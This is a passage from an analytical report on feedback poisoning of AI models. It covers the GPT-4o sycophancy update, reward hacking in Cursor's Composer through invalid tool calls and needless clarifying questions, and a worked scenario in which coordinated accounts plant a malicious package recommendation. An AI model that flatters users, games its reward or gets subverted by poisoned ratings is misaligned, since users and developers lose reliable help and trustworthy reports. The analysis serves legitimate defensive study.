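A thumbs-up was a weaker sign of quality in adversarial conversations than in others, but it was still associated with better replies. Complaints about off-topic replies were about as reliable in adversarial conversations as elsewhere. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from adversarial conversations was probably genuine.

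They also tried removing unreliable raters by training a model to predict ratings and discarding feedback from users who disagreed with its predictions too often. A reward model trained on the remaining ratings could tell good replies from bad ones 82.0% of the time, up from 80.7%. This small gain doesn't isolate the harm from dishonest ratings, because the filter also removes careless users and honest ones with unusual tastes.

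Whether the chatbot learned from users' messages or from their ratings mattered more. In tests on a smaller version, training it to imitate users' messages lowered the share of replies that a reward model judged good from 82.9% to 79.0%. Training it with a reward model built from users' ratings raised the share to 89.5%. A chatbot that copies how people talk, as Microsoft intended Tay to do, is therefore more exposed to abusive users than one that learns from users' ratings.

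The finished model, BlenderBot 3x, also learned from the paid judges' assessments. People rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Some hostile feedback presumably got through the filter, so the model seems to have learned from it and still improved.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had a problem with sycophancy that came from users who, as far as anyone knows, were sincere. On April 24 and 25, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

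OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in how the signals are weighted can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for 30% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model toward flattery on every question with similar scores.

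OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and the company published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence because its three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. Han and colleagues report that the version with the most weight on hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness than the version with none. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

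OpenAI's checks missed the problem for several reasons:

- The automated tests looked good, but none of those that decided on a release measured sycophancy.
- The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so a model trained to earn approval would tend to do well in them.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were good.

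OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's personality or honesty can block its release even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer volunteers an early trial, give more weight to expert testing, and announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

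Nobody reported coordinated gaming, so the case doesn't meet the first step. But the ratings did enter training, and the model got worse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so one person's ratings probably had little effect, but the users' shared liking for agreement mattered because it pushed the ratings in the same direction on almost every subject.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

OpenAI's update took days to release and withdraw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described a much faster cycle of training and release in March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. The rewards are based on users' responses to the current version. Cursor tests each new version and releases it only if it shows no serious decline.

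In a live comparison, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Kept edits and dissatisfied replies are presumably close to what the training rewards, so part of the gain may only show that the model got better at what it was rewarded for. Still, a kept edit is better evidence of quality than a heart on a chat message, because the user has usually looked at the edit or run it.

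The training also produced two kinds of reward hacking. Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every example in which the call was invalid, so an invalid call could never earn a bad score. If success scores +1 and failure −1, a model with a 30% chance of succeeding at a task averages −0.4 when it makes an honest attempt, but gets 0 when it makes an invalid call. Training therefore favoured invalid calls on any task the model was more likely to fail than complete. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

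In the second, subtler hack, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The habit was harder to condemn because some of these questions are useful. But nothing in the reward stopped it from growing, and the share of replies with edits would have dropped steeply if the company hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

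Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch in live training than in simulated training, because real users complain when a model doesn't do its job. Their examples only partly support this. The broken calls survived because the pipeline discarded the cases in which a user might have complained, and the company found the needless questions through its own monitoring.

### What a group could do to the same loop

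Cursor's account describes the model gaming the reward signal, but not users doing so. A user can try this without special access by keeping the edits he wants the model to repeat, deleting the others and replying angrily to them.

One person would have little effect on common subjects, since each cycle draws on billions of tokens (fragments of text or code) and the signal is so noisy that the company needs large batches to make progress. Obscure subjects are easier to manipulate. For example, a group might want Composer to recommend its own malicious software package for reading a rare file format. If a cycle contained a million edits from other users, and 200 of them involved that format, 100 accounts making ten edits each would supply only 0.1% of all edits but 83% of those involving the format. A general coding test probably wouldn't detect the change.

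The group would first have to get Composer to suggest the package, because this kind of training adjusts the probability of what the model itself wrote. Members could do this by mentioning the package in their project files, but the model might then learn merely to use a package when a project mentions it, which honest users also want. The laboratory attack that rewarded insecure code was easier because the model already wrote such code sometimes.

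Cursor's short training cycle would let attackers find out within hours whether a trick had worked, much as people who posted for Kaito's points could see what each post earned. But the cycle would also help Cursor recover, because the company trains each version almost entirely on responses to the version before it. If a group stopped after one day, later batches would contain none of its false signals, and honest users could gradually reverse its effect.

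Two of the company's plans would give each user more influence. It is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, and in a firm with 50 programmers, one resentful employee would be 2% of the users. It also expects Composer to work on longer tasks, which would produce less frequent but clearer feedback from users.

### Raters who get paid

Developers also pay people to judge answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and criticise several possible answers. A contractor can get paid for submitting ratings without judging the answers.

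There is good evidence that some contractors hired to train AI use AI to do the work. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Two said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, confirmed that it removes people it catches. An internal document tells reviewers to avoid AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and not to tell contractors what made them suspicious.

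An earlier case involved Scale AI, which supplied ratings and other training data to Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine, based on internal documents and accounts from former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors on a project meant for experts submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Many got paid, and some whom the company had caught hid their location to get back in. Scale AI disputes the story and says it removed spam before the data reached customers.

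The damage from such ratings depends on how they go wrong. Suppose three raters compare two answers, the majority decides, and an honest rater picks the better answer 80% of the time.

| The three raters | Majority picks the better answer |
|---|---|
| Three honest raters | 90% |
| Two honest, one choosing at random | 80% |
| Two honest, one who always chooses the worse answer | 64% |
| Three who copy the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time | 80% |

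The raters in the last row agree every time, so they look more reliable than they are, like the Bittensor validators who copy one another. Because their mistakes all follow the chatbot's biases, collecting more of the same ratings doesn't cancel them out, whereas it would if the raters chose at random.

A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they try to sabotage the training by choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people rate the same kind of material. The account comes from one anonymous person, but it is the most direct report of someone trying to corrupt the training of commercial models through their ratings. Nobody has shown that the ratings passed quality checks or that any model got worse.

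### Other possible cases

There appears to be no documented case in which ordinary users deliberately gamed the feedback of a deployed chatbot or coding assistant, their data demonstrably entered training, and the model got worse as a result. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, selected four prominent cases for its survey of data poisoning, and only one of them, Tay, was a chatbot attacked by its own users. The other three were attacks on Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION, a propaganda network called Pravda, and a research study on doses of the drug warfarin.

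The closest parallels come from security software. Nisos, a security company, cites attacks on Gmail's spam filter as a real-world example of data poisoning. Gmail users can mark a message as "not spam", so a spammer with many accounts can mark his own mail that way. PromptRiskDB describes a 2020 case in which someone uploaded many altered versions of one ransomware program to a virus-sharing service within a short time. Some of the altered files couldn't run but were still labeled as the same ransomware family. A detector trained on those labels might have learned to flag harmless files, but the uploads alone don't show that any detector did.

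Other people try to corrupt models through web pages. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to the programs that collect training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and on false posts that once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can pick up a false page when someone asks a question, so, as with Tay's repeated tweets, training may not have been involved. Neither campaign uses a reward channel, but both show that some people will organise to damage AI models.

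The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a campaign to copy the model behind ChatGPT. The people running the campaign wanted the model's answers and had no reason to corrupt the model. But if 15,000 accounts had each left ten hearts on Meta's chatbot, they would have produced 150,000 hearts, more than the 100,000 in the data for Meta's reward model. Han and colleagues did little to filter those data. They tried removing hearts on unsafe answers, saw only a slight improvement, and relied on a separate safety score instead.

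### Why a lack of reports proves little

Outsiders know about Tay because it posted in public, and about the GPT-4o update because its flattery was obvious to millions of people. A false claim about an obscure drug, or a bad habit with one software package, would be much harder to notice. Anyone who did notice it would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, since models make so many.

Only the developer could trace such an error to particular ratings, and developers say little about their training data. The details of OpenAI's rating projects came from leaked documents, and OpenAI admitted that its release notes for the GPT-4o update had said too little about what had changed. A company that discovers an attack also has good reason not to disclose it, because a description of what worked would help the next attacker, and an attacker who succeeds undetected gains nothing by announcing it.

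If each successful attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, five attacks would all stay hidden 59% of the time, and twenty would all stay hidden 12% of the time. The lack of public reports would then be some evidence against frequent successful attacks, but almost none against a few.

BlenderBot 3 is a partial exception to the secrecy because Meta published conversations and ratings from users who consented. Independent researchers can therefore look for suspicious raters. Meta's later paper on hearts gives a few examples of the training data, and one of its main charts omits the chatbot's actual rates of hearts.
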